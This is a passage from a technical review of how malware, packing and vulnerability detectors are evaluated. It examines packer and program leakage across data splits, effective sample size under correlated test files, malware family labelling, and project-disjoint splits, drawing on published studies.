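*Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, from December 2025, is more optimistic, concluding that image networks generalise well to unknown packers, though its networks only decide whether a file is packed. They reached about 96% accuracy on known packers. To create an unknown packer, the researchers modified Lime Crypter, a tool popular with criminals, by renaming some of its functions and adding a compression step. Detect It Easy, a program that identifies packers by their signatures, then no longer recognised any files packed with the modified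 version.

The test set contained 3,661 unpacked and 2,866 packed files, all benign. Of the two networks, VGG16 recognised most of the packed files with high confidence, while the other made more mistakes and had lower confidence. The paper presents these results as plots of confidence, without error rates. The test included only one new packer, so it gives limited support to the claim about unknown packers in general.

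Li and colleagues designed a broader test for the same task, using different packers for training and testing. They chose packers from several release years and levels of complexity, and report that detection remained effective across packer types.

Packing detection plausibly transfers to unseen packers better than malware detection does. Nearly every packer leaves a block of compressed or encrypted data beside a small stub, so a model can learn what packers have in common. A malware detector has to rely on whatever each packer leaves of the original program, which varies between packers. Success in detecting packing by unseen packers is therefore little evidence that a malware detector will work on files packed with them.

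### Balancing packed and unpacked files

Another approach is to keep a random split but control how much of each part is packed. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign Windows programs, again as images. They labelled each file as packed or unpacked using Detect It Easy, which gave four groups of packed and unpacked malware and packed and unpacked benign programs. They then split the files at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping the proportions of the four groups the same in each part. Their network learned to detect malware and packing together, and used its packing estimate to adjust its malware prediction.

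Packing alone barely distinguishes malware from benign files in this dataset, since 76.20% of the malware and 73.08% of the benign files are packed. A detector that flagged every packed file would have a balanced accuracy of 51.6%. The network reached 85.21%, so it must have used more than the presence of packing. Keeping the proportion of packed files equal in training and test also prevents a chance excess of them from distorting the score.

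The split does not control which packers the files come from. If all the packed benign files came from four packers and all the packed malware from five others, the four groups would have exactly the same sizes, but the network could still recognise malware by its packer, as the random forest did in the test with swapped packers. The ViPER data may contain a milder version of this problem. The label "packed" includes installers, and Qaiser and colleagues note that packed benign software, such as installers and archives, has a more structured texture than packed malware. They treat this difference as a useful signal for the network, but it could equally come from the tools that benign and malware authors happened to use.

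The split also does not keep all of a packer's files, or all copies of a program, in the same set. A random split gives the test set roughly the same mix of packers as the training set, and stratifying by packing state makes the two sets slightly more alike. Qaiser and colleagues say that their test result reflects the true operational distribution of the four groups. That claim is fair only for future files from the same sources and packers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the network caught 46.35% of the malware, and the design provides no estimate of how far that rate would fall on a new packer.

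Detect It Easy reports the names of the packers it recognises, so the same data would allow a test on common packers withheld from training. Custom packers are harder to test because files without a recognised signature or structural sign of packing are labelled unpacked. Some of the 23,800 "unpacked" malicious files may therefore have been packed with packers that the tool does not recognise.

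## Separating by packer and by program at once

In a withheld-packer test, no training file has the test file's stub, but the detector may have trained on the same program under another packer. To separate the effects of packer and program, a researcher can sort the test files by whether their packer and their program appeared in training, which gives four cells. The table shows invented accuracies for one detector.

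| | Packer also in training | Packer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Program also in training, under another packer | 98% | 80% |
| Program withheld | 90% | 74% |

A program counts as withheld only if its versions and derivatives are absent from training too.

The 98% applies to known programs and known packers, such as a password stealer that appears as a UPX file in the training data and as a Themida file in the test data, when other Themida files were in training. A random split of a repacked collection puts most test files in this cell. The 90% applies to new programs packed with known packers, and the 80% to known programs whose makers have switched to a packer the detector was not trained on. Only the 74% measures the detector on new programs packed with new packers.

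The difference between the two rows for the same packers measures how much accuracy the detector gains from remembering programs, which here is 8 points under known packers and 6 points under the withheld one. The difference between the columns measures how much accuracy drops on a new packer. The bottom row gives the cleaner estimate of that drop, 16 points, because no program in it has a copy in training. A study that reported only a random split and an ordinary withheld-packer test would include the 98% and 80% figures but not the 74% accuracy on new programs under the withheld packer.

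These comparisons are fair only if the cells contain similar programs. Packers fail on different programs, so the withheld packer's files may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to its stub. The researcher can restrict the comparison to programs that every packer handled, and should score all four cells with the same trained model. The researcher should also report false positives and missed malware separately, since benign and malicious files may overlap with the training data to different degrees.

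### A grid of 50 files

Suppose a researcher packs 10 programs with each of 5 packers and then withholds one packer and two programs.

| | Four training packers | Withheld packer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight training programs | 32 files, for training | 8 files |
| Two withheld programs | 8 files | 2 files |

Only 2 of the 50 files test a new program under a new packer. The 16 files in the mixed cells cannot go into training, because half of them use the withheld packer and the other half come from the withheld programs. The researcher can use them as test files for the cells they belong to or discard them. The cell for known packers and known programs has no test files. To fill it, the researcher could move one file from each of the eight training programs, choosing them so that two come from each packer. That leaves 24 training files, with each program under three packers.

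If every program is packed with every packer, withholding a fifth of the packers and a fifth of the programs leaves 64% of the files for training. Another 32% have either a withheld packer or a withheld program, and the remaining 4% have both, which makes them the strictest test. Withholding half of each increases the strictest test set to a quarter of the files but leaves only a quarter for training.

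Rotating which packer and programs are withheld makes better use of a small grid. Five packers and five pairs of programs give 25 combinations to withhold, so over 25 training runs each file is tested exactly once with both its packer and its program absent from training. The 50 results are not independent, because they come from only ten programs and five packers, and the margin of error depends mostly on those two numbers.

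FFRI's *Evaluation of packer type estimation/detection tools* (2020) describes PackingData, a grid of 130 programs packed with 19 packers. It has 2,469 packed files rather than 2,470 because one packer handled only 129 of the programs. Withholding one packer and 26 programs would leave about 1,870 files for training but only 26 test files in which both the program and the packer are unseen, so one wrong answer would change the score on those files by almost four points.

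Wrong packer labels can undo the separation. FFRI found packed files in PackingData's folder of unpacked programs, including one packed with UPX. If UPX were withheld from training, that file would still put the UPX stub into the training data under the label "not packed". *Dataset of packed PE samples* (packing-box, 2021), a cleaned version of PackingData, leaves out such files. It also leaves out "packed" files that had the same hash as the original because the packer had failed. These would otherwise count as tests of a new packer, although they are just the unpacked programs.

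### What a withheld packer leaves in training

Aghakhani and colleagues used 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files per packer in their withheld-packer test. Neither their paper nor the notes they published with the dataset describes a step that keeps other packed copies of the test programs out of training.

They do not report the overlap, but their totals allow an estimate. If the programs for each packer were drawn independently at random from all 17,043 benign programs, a given program had a 5,235/17,043, or 30.7%, chance of being in any one packer's sample. The chance that it was in none of the eight training packers' samples is (1 − 0.307)^8, about 5%. So about 95% of the benign test programs would also be in the training data under another packer, and a benign test program would have 2.5 copies there on average. For malware, the chance per packer is 5,235/33,681, or 15.5%, and the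 overlap would be about 74%.

The real overlap may be different, because no packer handled every program. At one extreme, the packers' failures could be nested, so that any program one packer could pack, every more successful packer could pack too. Withholding Obsidium, which packed nearly all the benign programs, would then reduce the benign overlap to about 75%. Withholding tElock, which packed only 5,235 of them, would put it at practically 100%.

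An overlap of 95% leaves the false positive rate on new programs almost undetermined. With UPX withheld, the classifier flagged 11.21% of the benign test files. If 5% of those files contained new programs, the classifier could have had the same overall rate whether it flagged all of the new ones or none of them.

The overlap also complicates the comparison with classifiers trained on a single packer. Each program has only one file per packer, so a random split of one packer's files puts different programs in the training and test sets, except for versions of the same program. The single-packer results therefore mostly measure performance on new programs under a known packer, while the withheld-packer results mostly measure performance on known programs under a new packer. The classifier trained without MPRESS may have flagged fewer benign MPRESS files than the one trained on them because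 it had memorized the same programs under other packers. Its larger training set may also have helped, with 83,760 files compared with at most about 15,500 for the MPRESS classifier.

Having the same programs in the training data did not always help with a new packer. The withheld-packer classifier did worst on kkrunchy, although most of the benign programs in that test were probably in the training data. kkrunchy removes the version information and usually the Rich header, either of which could have identified a program. Memorizing a program helps a classifier under a new packer only if both packers leave the same traces of that program.

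The dataset allows a stricter test than the one in the paper. Its unpacked_sample_sha1 column records the hash of the original file behind each packed one, so a researcher can withhold a fifth of those hashes along with a packer. With tElock withheld, about 1,050 benign test files would share neither a packer nor an original file with the training data. That is enough to measure a false positive rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 points, but at a rate of 0.1% the expected number of false alarms is only about one. The researcher would still need another way to group versions of the same program, because their hashes differ.

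Later studies that reuse the data have the same problem. Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022) examined how packing affects static and dynamic detectors, using 70,062 packed files from ten packers. Nine of the ten have the same names as the public packers in the 2020 dataset. If all the files came from that dataset, which has only 50,724 programs, at least 19,338 of them repeat a program also present under another packer.

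### New programs under old and new packers

Rietveldt's thesis on family classification, which kept all packed copies of a program on one side of the split, provides real figures for two of the four cells. A network's score on the packer it was trained on shows how well it classifies new programs under a known packer, and its scores on other packers show the same for new programs under a new packer.

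The fairest way to measure how much an unfamiliar packer lowers F1 is to compare networks on the same test files. On files packed with UPX's LZMA option, the network trained on such files had an F1 of 0.80 and the one trained on UPX's default setting had 0.34, a difference of 0.46. The second network's drop of 0.61, from 0.95 on default UPX files, overstates the effect of the unfamiliar setting because LZMA files were harder even for the network trained on them. That network had an F1 of 1.00 on every class except four families of Linux malware, where F1 ranged from 0.00 to 0.65.

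The thesis has no test files from training programs, so it gives no estimate of how much memorizing programs would have raised the scores. Memorization may still have had some effect, because splitting by the unpacked file's hash does not group near-copies, and Rietveldt notes that the synthetic samples may be more alike than real malware is.

### Pack-ALM

Li and colleagues applied both rules when they built Pack-ALM, a packing detector they presented at the CCS security conference in October 2025. They call the combination program-level separation, although it covers packers as well as programs. Each packer, along with its versions and derivatives, may be in the training data or the test data but not both, and the same applies to each packed program.

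Pack-ALM first translates the whole file, including its data, into processor instructions. Actual code gives sensible sequences. Ordinary data, such as the string "kernel32.dll", gives nonsense with some regular patterns, while packed data gives nonsense with fewer. Li and colleagues then replace numeric constants with general markers, partly so that the language model cannot rely on numbers specific to one packer. The model classifies stretches of 100 instructions as code, ordinary data or packed data.

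Li and colleagues train the model in two stages. They first pre-train it, without labels, to predict parts of instructions that they have hidden or swapped. They then fine-tune it to distinguish the three classes. They use different programs for pre-training, fine-tuning and testing.

| Stage | Unpacked programs | Packed files |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,207, from SourceForge, Linux and a disassembly benchmark | None |
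| Fine-tuning | 2,388, from Windows and the same benchmark | 1,990, from ten packers and low-entropy techniques |
| Test on stretches of a file | 803 | 1,090, from other packers and low-entropy techniques |
| Test on whole files | 9,828, from SourceForge | 3,776 from standard packers and 13,553 low-entropy malware files |

Separating the pre-training data matters because a model can learn patterns in a program's instructions without labels. If the same program were later in the test set, the model would already have been trained to predict the patterns in its code and data. Splitting only the labelled data would not prevent this.

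Li and colleagues used packers including FSG, ASPack, MPRESS and kkrunchy for fine-tuning, and packers including UPX, Themida, VMProtect and Petite for testing. They kept all releases of a packer together, so the six UPX releases they used, from 1.0 to 3.96, are all in the test set. Rietveldt's results with different UPX settings support this choice. The paper's main text gives ten packers for testing, but its appendix lists nine.

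In the main test on new packers, Pack-ALM distinguished packed data from ordinary data with an F1 of 89.11% on 8 million instructions, half from each. Li and colleagues retrained four existing models on the same pre-training and fine-tuning data, and they scored between 79.00% and 79.85%. An entropy cut-off of 7.0 scored 44.39%, because it missed more than 70% of the packed data.

Pack-ALM's advantage was much smaller in separating code from data of either kind, where it scored 97.73% and the best of the other models scored 97.57%. Some of the other models still had trouble with new stubs. XDA, which takes raw bytes, recognised 99.10% of instructions in ordinary programs as code but only 76.80% of those in the stubs of the test packers. Pack-ALM recognised 99.43% and 92.01%, respectively.

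To classify whole files, Li and colleagues trained a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on Pack-ALM's output. It flagged 29 of the 9,828 unpacked programs (0.30%) as packed, and detected 99.05% of the files packed with standard packers and 95.32% of the low-entropy malware.

### What Pack-ALM's rule leaves open

The clearest gap is in low-entropy packing. These techniques keep packed data from looking random, for example by reordering its bytes or by encoding it in Base64, which uses only 64 characters and so cannot exceed 6 bits of entropy per byte. Li and colleagues used low-entropy samples in both fine-tuning and testing. They state that the packers and programs differ between the two, but neither list in the appendix includes the low-entropy techniques, and they do not say which techniques they used for which stage. If they used the same technique in both, Pack-ALM's accuracy of 92 to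 96% on four low-entropy techniques is weak evidence of how well it handles new packers.

The problem is harder with the 13,553 low-entropy malware files, which came from an earlier study of malware found in use. The malware writers may have written their own packers, and no list of those packers exists to check against the training data. Even the labels "packed" and "unpacked" are uncertain in that collection. Li and colleagues found a sample labelled unpacked that contained a complete UPX-packed program.

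It is also unclear whether the test files from standard packers include packers that Pack-ALM saw in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took these files from packing-box's version of PackingData. The original collection covers 19 packers, including eight of the ten used to fine-tune Pack-ALM, among them FSG, MPRESS and ASPack. The general rule would require leaving out all eight, but the paper does not list the packers these files represent. The 3,776 test files outnumber the original's 2,469 packed files, so some must come from elsewhere. If Li and colleagues left out the eight, the 99.05% is a result for new packers; otherwise, part of it belongs in the cell for known ones.

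SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects, supplied programs for both pre-training and testing. Projects there often have many releases, and one project may reuse another's code. Li and colleagues say that their rule covers versions and derivatives but do not describe how they identified them among thousands of programs. The rule cannot separate any related programs they missed.

Pack-ALM's false positive rate of 0.30% may be affected by the training and test programs coming from the same source, even if no programs are related across the two sets. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an entropy threshold of 7.0 applied to whole files flagged 2.00% of Windows system programs but 16.60% of SourceForge programs. Rates can therefore differ greatly between sources. A test on unpacked programs from a third source would show whether Pack-ALM's rate stays low there.

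Li and colleagues did not test the models on a split with overlap, so their results do not measure how much the separation lowered the scores. The nine-point lead in F1 shows which model did best under a strict rule, which is useful for choosing between them. Measuring the rule's effect would require test files from the other cells, such as withheld programs packed with the fine-tuning packers. The paper also combines the results for all the test packers into one score. Separate scores would show whether Pack-ALM fails badly on one or two packers, as Aghakhani and colleagues' malware detector did.

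### When the label is the packer

The effect of recognising a program from the training data depends on the task. In malware detection and family classification, all packed copies of a program have the same label, so recognising the program gives the right answer. In packing detection, the packed copies share a label but the unpacked original has the opposite one. If the training data contained a program only in unpacked form, the detector would be more likely to misclassify its packed copy. In packer identification, each packer's copy has a different label, so recognising the program does not help and may mislead.

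This makes PackHero, the packer identifier by Di Gennaro and colleagues, a useful contrast. They evaluated it on Aghakhani and colleagues' repacked dataset, where withholding a packer leaves many programs in both the training and test data. PackHero extracts the stub's part of a file's call graph and compares it with stored graphs from known packers. Its neural network learns from pairs of graphs, labelled similar if they come from the same packer. The F1 averaged over packers was 93.7% with 10 files per packer and 98.3% with 100.

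Program overlap is unlikely to have inflated these scores. Even 100 files from each of the nine public packers would contain at most 900 different programs, under 2% of the 50,724 in the dataset. Any overlap would also have made the task harder for PackHero, because the same program would appear under two different labels.

The packers, however, had to be in both the training and test data, since the system cannot name a packer that it has no example of. The score therefore applies to known packers. It may be high partly because Aghakhani and colleagues produced all the packed files in one project, where a packer's stub may vary less than across the releases and settings that criminals use. Li and colleagues also ran PackHero on their 3,776 files from standard packers, and it recognised only 63.06% as packed. That result measures packing detection, so it is not directly comparable with the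 F1 for naming packers. Li and colleagues attribute the weak performance to packers that PackHero had no examples of.

Di Gennaro and colleagues designed PackHero to add a new packer from a few files without extensive retraining, so a packer can be new to the neural network but present among the stored graphs. To test this, a researcher would withhold the packer while training the network, store the graphs of ten files packed with it, and test on other programs packed with it, including files made with other releases and settings.

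## Keeping all versions and files of one project together

Many programs appear in a dataset several times even without packing. A text editor with monthly updates has twelve releases a year, most with nearly identical code. Each release also contains several files, such as the editor, its libraries and an uninstaller, which the developer built with the same tools and often signed with the same certificate. A random split puts some of these files in the training data and others in the test data.

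Separating only the malware would leave the false positive rate wrong, because that rate depends only on the benign test files. Suppose 40% of those files come from products with another release in the training data, and the detector flags 0.2% of them but 2% of files from new products. The measured rate is 0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 2%, or 1.28%, although the rate for new products is 2%.

Removing files with identical code does little about this, because two releases that differ in a single function both stay in the dataset.

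### Splitting benign files by component

Basciano and colleagues gathered 198,461 benign Windows files from MSYS2, Cygwin, packages for Microsoft's winget installer, a Windows 10 installation image and the contents of other installers. They assigned whole software components to training, validation or testing.

They split the BODMAS malware by date, training on files first seen up to October 2019, validating on those from November and December, and testing on those from January to September 2020. They could not split the benign files this way because those files had no reliable first-seen dates.

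Before splitting, they kept one file from each code species, which removed 79.8% of BODMAS and left 11,562 files. Slightly altered versions of the same malware remain after this step, so a strain from December 2019 could have a close successor in the test set.

Basciano and colleagues did not train the same detectors on a random split of the benign files, so their results don't show whether the component split raised the false positive rate, or by how much.

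The results do show how well a threshold works on unfamiliar software. Each detector's threshold was the lowest that flagged at most 1% of the 2,785 benign validation files, which allowed 27 false positives. On the 6,126 benign test files, the ten detectors in the main comparison flagged between 0.95% and 1.91%, and nine of the ten exceeded 1%. All the detectors used the same validation and test files, so these nine results are not independent evidence.

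If the files were independent, a 1% rate would have a standard error of 0.19 points on the validation files and 0.13 points on the test files, or about 0.23 points combined. The highest rate, 1.91%, is four combined standard errors above the target, so chance variation among independent files is unlikely to explain it. One possible reason is that the researchers also used the validation files to tune the detectors, which can make the scores on those files too favourable. Another is that detectors tend to flag related files together, which makes a false positive rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent files.

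### How many independent files a test set contains

Suppose a test set has 5,000 benign files, 10 versions of each of 500 programs. If the true false positive rate p is 1% and the correlation ρ between the detector's errors on two versions of one program is 0.9, a detector that flags one version will flag any other version of that program with a probability of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99, or about 90%.

The variance of the number of false positives among m versions of one program has two parts. Each version contributes p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). Adding these up over all programs and dividing by n², where n is the number of files, gives the variance of the measured rate:

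p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For independent files the variance would be p(1 − p)/n, so the bracket is the factor by which repetition inflates it. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent files that would give the same variance. Here it is 5,000/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 5,000/9.1, or about 550.

The standard error of a 1% false positive rate is therefore 0.42 percentage points instead of 0.14. A detector with a true rate of 1% could easily have a measured rate of 0.6% or 1.4%.

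Collecting more versions of each program barely increases the effective size. With 100 versions of each of the 500 programs, the test set would have 50,000 files but an effective size of about 555. Uneven groups lower it. If one program supplied 500 of the 5,000 files and the rest were split equally among the other 499, the effective size would fall to about 95, because that one program would determine a tenth of the result.

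A component split does not change this, because all versions of a test program are still in the test set and their errors are still correlated. The researcher has to account for that correlation when calculating the margin of error.

One way to estimate the uncertainty in a test score is to resample whole programs instead of individual files. The researcher draws programs at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many programs as the test set, and includes every file of each program drawn. The researcher then computes the score on this sample, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

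Basciano and colleagues computed intervals for their AUROCs by resampling malware families and groups of benign software 2,000 times. They used the language model CLM-8B in three ways. The weakest, asking it a single question about whether the file is malware, had an AUROC of 0.719, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.796. A standard approximation for independent files would give roughly 0.71 to 0.73, about an eighth as wide. For S1Mal, the detector they propose, the interval was 0.991 to 0.997, about twice as wide as the same approximation gives. The extra width comes from malware families as well as benign software, so it does not show how strongly the benign files alone are related.

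The false positive rates, however, have Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treat every file as an independent trial. S1Mal flagged 89 benign test files (1.45%), which gives an interval of about 1.2% to 1.8%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The problem is most serious at very low false positive rates. A rate of 0.1% allows only six false alarms among the 6,126 benign test files. S1Mal's detection rate of 59.15% at that level therefore depends on the scores of a handful of benign files, some of which may belong to the same product. Basciano and colleagues say that setting a threshold at 0.1% would require tens of thousands of benign validation files. Those files would also have to come from many different programs.

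### Differences that a component split leaves in place

A model can still rely on shortcuts after a component split. In a pilot, Basciano and colleagues found that the year in which a file was compiled separated malware from benign files with an AUROC of 0.83. The name of the compiler or other build tool did so with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80.

They therefore kept these fields out of the text the models received, along with file names, hashes, antivirus results and the header fields that reveal disarmed malware. They replaced years, build paths and unusual section names with neutral labels, and chose benign files with the same mix of 32-bit and 64-bit programs, and of executables and libraries, as the malware used for development. If a tool failed on a file, they did not score that file, because a model could otherwise have treated missing information as a sign that there was nothing to find.

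To measure the effect of the neutral labels, Basciano and colleagues also ran one detector without them. Its AUROC rose by only 0.0012, so the detector gained little from the clues that the labels hide. Descriptions of benign programs were still longer than those of malware, averaging 6,229 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) compared with 4,385 in a trial run. The researchers suggest matching the lengths to find out whether this matters.

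### Packages from PyPI and npm

Versions are easier to group when a registry records them. PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, list every release under its package name. Attackers publish malicious packages on both, and researchers train detectors to find them.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, assigned 80% of packages to training and 20% to testing. They split by package because splitting by file or function could put parts of one package in both sets. Before the split, they merged or removed packages with the same name and version, identical archives or very similar code. They derived the detector's rules for suspicious behaviour from the training packages only.

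Their description leaves open whether two releases with the same name but different version numbers count as one package. If they count as two, releases whose code differs enough to pass the similarity check could end up on opposite sides of the training-test split.

Grouping by package name can also be too narrow. The malicious packages that Gao and colleagues use as examples include 10Cent11 and 15Cent, with version numbers 999.0.4 and 999.0.1. The names suggest that one attacker uploaded nearly the same code repeatedly. If so, only the similarity check would keep these packages together.

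Another approach is to keep one version of each package. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a dataset with one random version of each of 11,988 benign PyPI packages, since versions of a package differ very little. The malicious part has 9,552 packages in 10,906 versions. It evidently kept all those versions, because the training and test parts together have 22,894 entries, the sum of 11,988 and 10,906. If the researchers split the malicious versions individually, up to 1,354 of them could have had another version of the same package on the other side of the split, which would raise the detection rate but not the false positive rate.

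The *MOLOT System Card* (2026), which describes a detector for Python and JavaScript packages, reports that duplicates were removed because some malicious projects differed only by version.

Keeping only one version of each package makes the test results more nearly independent, and it loses little useful training data if the versions are almost identical. Keeping all versions in one group is better when the differences between them matter. For example, an attacker who takes over a legitimate package may publish one malicious release after years of harmless ones, and a researcher who kept a random version would probably discard the malicious one.

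Separating packages does not remove the code that different packages share. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, studied a different task, predicting the destinations of jumps that a compiled program computes as it runs. They put each package entirely in one part of the split because programs from the same package often share code templates, compiler options and libraries. They then deleted test items whose function had the same sequence of instruction names as a training function. This removed between 1.18% and 15.32% of the test items, depending on the type of jump.

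They also retested Callee, an earlier system, on its own dataset after separating the packages and removing repeated functions. Its F1 was 90.92%, down from the 94.6% its developers had reported, so its shortfall from a perfect score grew from 5.4 points to 9.1. Some of the drop could come from retraining the system rather than from removing leakage.

### Withheld projects in vulnerability detection

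Researchers who train models to find vulnerable code face the same problem. Their datasets usually consist of single functions, so one project can contribute hundreds of items with the same authors, naming habits and helper functions. A project-disjoint split puts all of a project's functions in either the training set or the test set.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a stricter version of this. The researchers assigned whole repositories to training, validation or testing, then kept only one function from each commit that fixed a vulnerability, because functions repaired together have the same underlying flaw. After they also removed functions that their analysis tool could not process, 1,122 functions from 275 repositories remained.

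*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tests four fine-tuned models on both a project-level split and a random split. The benchmark has 30,637 Java methods (functions) from more than 700 projects, and the task is to decide whether a method is vulnerable. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well a model ranks vulnerable methods above others across all thresholds.

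| Model | F1, random split | F1, withheld projects | PR-AUC, withheld projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.346 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.366 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.310 |

The random split also gave the wrong ranking. UniXcoder and CodeBERT did best on it, but GraphCodeBERT overtook CodeBERT on withheld projects. Szolnoki and Antal say that the results reproduce the fall of 15 to 40 points that an earlier study found for C and C++, but the individual falls range more widely, from 9 points for GraphCodeBERT to 42 for CodeBERT.

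### Leakage or harder projects

The fall in scores from a random split to a project-level split does not measure leakage alone. Code from an unfamiliar project can use different libraries, conventions and kinds of check, so it may be harder to classify even if the random split contained no copies.

Part of the fall can also come from the threshold. CodeBERT's F1 of zero means it correctly flagged no vulnerable methods at the default threshold of 0.5. But its PR-AUC was almost the same as UniXcoder's, so it ranked the methods about as well. A lower threshold would have given it a much better F1. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, saw something similar in C and C++ code. On projects absent from training, most of their models found almost no vulnerable functions at the threshold carried over from validation. One of these models still had a PR-AUC of 0.472 on those projects, compared with 0.134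 on the main test. The two PR-AUCs are hard to compare because the measure rises with the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. Le and Huynh also no longer have the individual predictions needed to check the cause.

JavaVulBench also includes a split made after removing near-duplicates, which should show how much of the fall comes from copies. Szolnoki and Antal report that this split is currently equivalent to the random one, so the removal had no effect. Near-copies may be too rare to explain the fall, or the filter may be missing them, since the benchmark pairs almost every vulnerable method with its repaired version and such pairs often differ by only a line or two.

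*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports that PR-AUC fell from 0.642 on a random split to 0.436 on a cross-project split, and attributes the drop to differences between projects. The PR-AUC of a model given only numerical code metrics fell by about as much, from 0.638 to 0.434. That model cannot recognise a project by the names in its code, so memorised names are unlikely to be the main cause. It could still recognise an exact copy, because the copy has the same metrics.

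The best evidence that withheld projects are inherently harder comes from Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They paired each vulnerable C or C++ function with its repaired version, kept both versions on the same side of the split, and discarded any pair in which either version duplicated another function, leaving 8,065 pairs. They then tested a fine-tuned CodeBERT on pairs resembling the training data and on pairs from projects absent from that data.

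The model classified both the vulnerable function and its repaired version correctly in 39.5% of pairs from familiar projects but only 18.9% of pairs from withheld projects, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on single functions from withheld projects was 51.7%. Together, the 18.9% and 51.7% figures imply that it gave both functions the same verdict in about two-thirds of the pairs, so it mostly did not distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones. It also flagged 50.7% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. The researchers had removed exact copies, so these cannot explain the gap between familiar and withheld projects.

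Near-copies might still explain some of it, since the filter caught only identical functions. Across the whole test set, accuracy was 83.4% on the 10% of functions closest to a training function in the model's internal representation and 47.9% on the 10% farthest away. The closest functions could be variants of training functions or just the kind of code that the model had learned to judge. The withheld projects supplied only about 148 pairs, and pairs from one project are unlikely to be independent, so the 18.9% is less certain than it would be with that many independent pairs.

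## Splitting by malware family, by date and by collection

Grouping files by project requires knowing which project each file belongs to. Malware seldom comes with that information, so researchers usually split it in other ways. They keep whole malware families out of training, train on older files and test on newer ones, or test on a collection that someone else assembled. These methods prevent some of the leakage that program-level separation targets, and some that it misses.

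### How a file gets its family name

Dataset makers rarely have the source code that defines a malware family. Most take family names from antivirus products, using tools such as AVClass, which combines the detection names that different products give a file.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which nine products scan a file. Three call it Andromeda or Androm, two call it Gamarue, one calls it Wauchos, two give only generic names, and one wrongly calls it Zbot. A labelling tool first breaks each detection name into parts and discards serial suffixes and the parts that describe behaviour or file type, so Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz becomes Andromeda. It then merges Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos, which are names for the same family, so that family gets six votes and Zbot gets one.

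AVClass can merge two family names if one nearly always appears alongside the other, even when the reverse is not true, and this sometimes joins different families. ClarAVy, a newer tool, requires each name to nearly always appear with the other, unless the two are spelled alike. It also counts antivirus products that share a scanning engine as one vote and estimates how often each product confuses one family with another.

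Family names assigned by automatic tools are still unreliable. On MOTIF, whose family names come from analysts' published reports, Joyce and colleagues found that AVClass named the correct family only 46.78% of the time. ClarAVy, which supplied the family names in EMBER2024, is 8 percentage points more accurate on MOTIF than the best earlier tool. Names also change as antivirus firms revise their detections. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) relabelled 239,417 malicious files 54 days after they finished collecting them, and 9.7% had a different family name. If one family has two names, a split by family can put closely related programs in both the training and test data.

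### Families that share code

Programs with different family names can descend from the same code even when the names are correct, because malware authors copy from one another. Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues (2020), in *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware*, traced this copying in 93,652 malicious Linux programs for routers, cameras and similar devices, uploaded to VirusTotal between January 2015 and August 2018. They excluded library code, because 94% of the programs had their libraries built in, and compared the remaining functions. They then linked each program to its closest relatives and labelled the resulting tree with AVClass names.

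Gafgyt, Mirai and Tsunami, three families whose source code is available online, made up most of the collection. Gafgyt shared 189 functions with Tsunami and 115 with Mirai, counting functions with a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on Gafgyt and testing on Tsunami would put much of the same code in both sets, even though the sets would have no family in common.

Some of the names were also wrong or arbitrary. Cozzi and colleagues found 62 programs whose names did not fit their code and 56 unnamed programs whose relatives suggested a name. Twelve samples of Remaiten, a botnet program that borrows from both Tsunami and Gafgyt, were named Gafgyt. Samples named Kluh closely resembled one named Ganiw and appeared three months later, so they were probably a later version of the same program, but a split by family would treat Kluh as a new family.

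This kind of genealogy is practical for such malware because its authors rarely disguise the code, and those who used a packer used a variation of UPX. On Windows, packing would hide many of the links. The line between families is also partly a matter of convention. For MOTIF, Joyce and colleagues counted a renamed program as a variant if it had gained significant functions and later reports used the new name. If only the name had changed, they counted the two names as aliases. Under that rule, a variant can be a separate family even though it derives from the same program.

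### Keeping whole families out of training

The advice to separate malware families goes back at least to *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012), which reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Its guideline allows families to appear in both the training and test data if the aim is to build a general model of each family from some of its files, but not if a paper claims to detect previously unseen types of malware. The guideline applied to eight of the reviewed papers, none of which discussed it.

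*Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses family separation to make a test harder by a chosen amount. On an ordinary split, good detectors make so few errors that an improvement is difficult to see without millions of files. The researchers took 184 malware families with 10,000 files each from VirusShare, labelled them with AVClass and added benign files from EMBER. They then trained a separate MalConv network on each family and an equal number of benign files, and measured how much of every other family each network detected.

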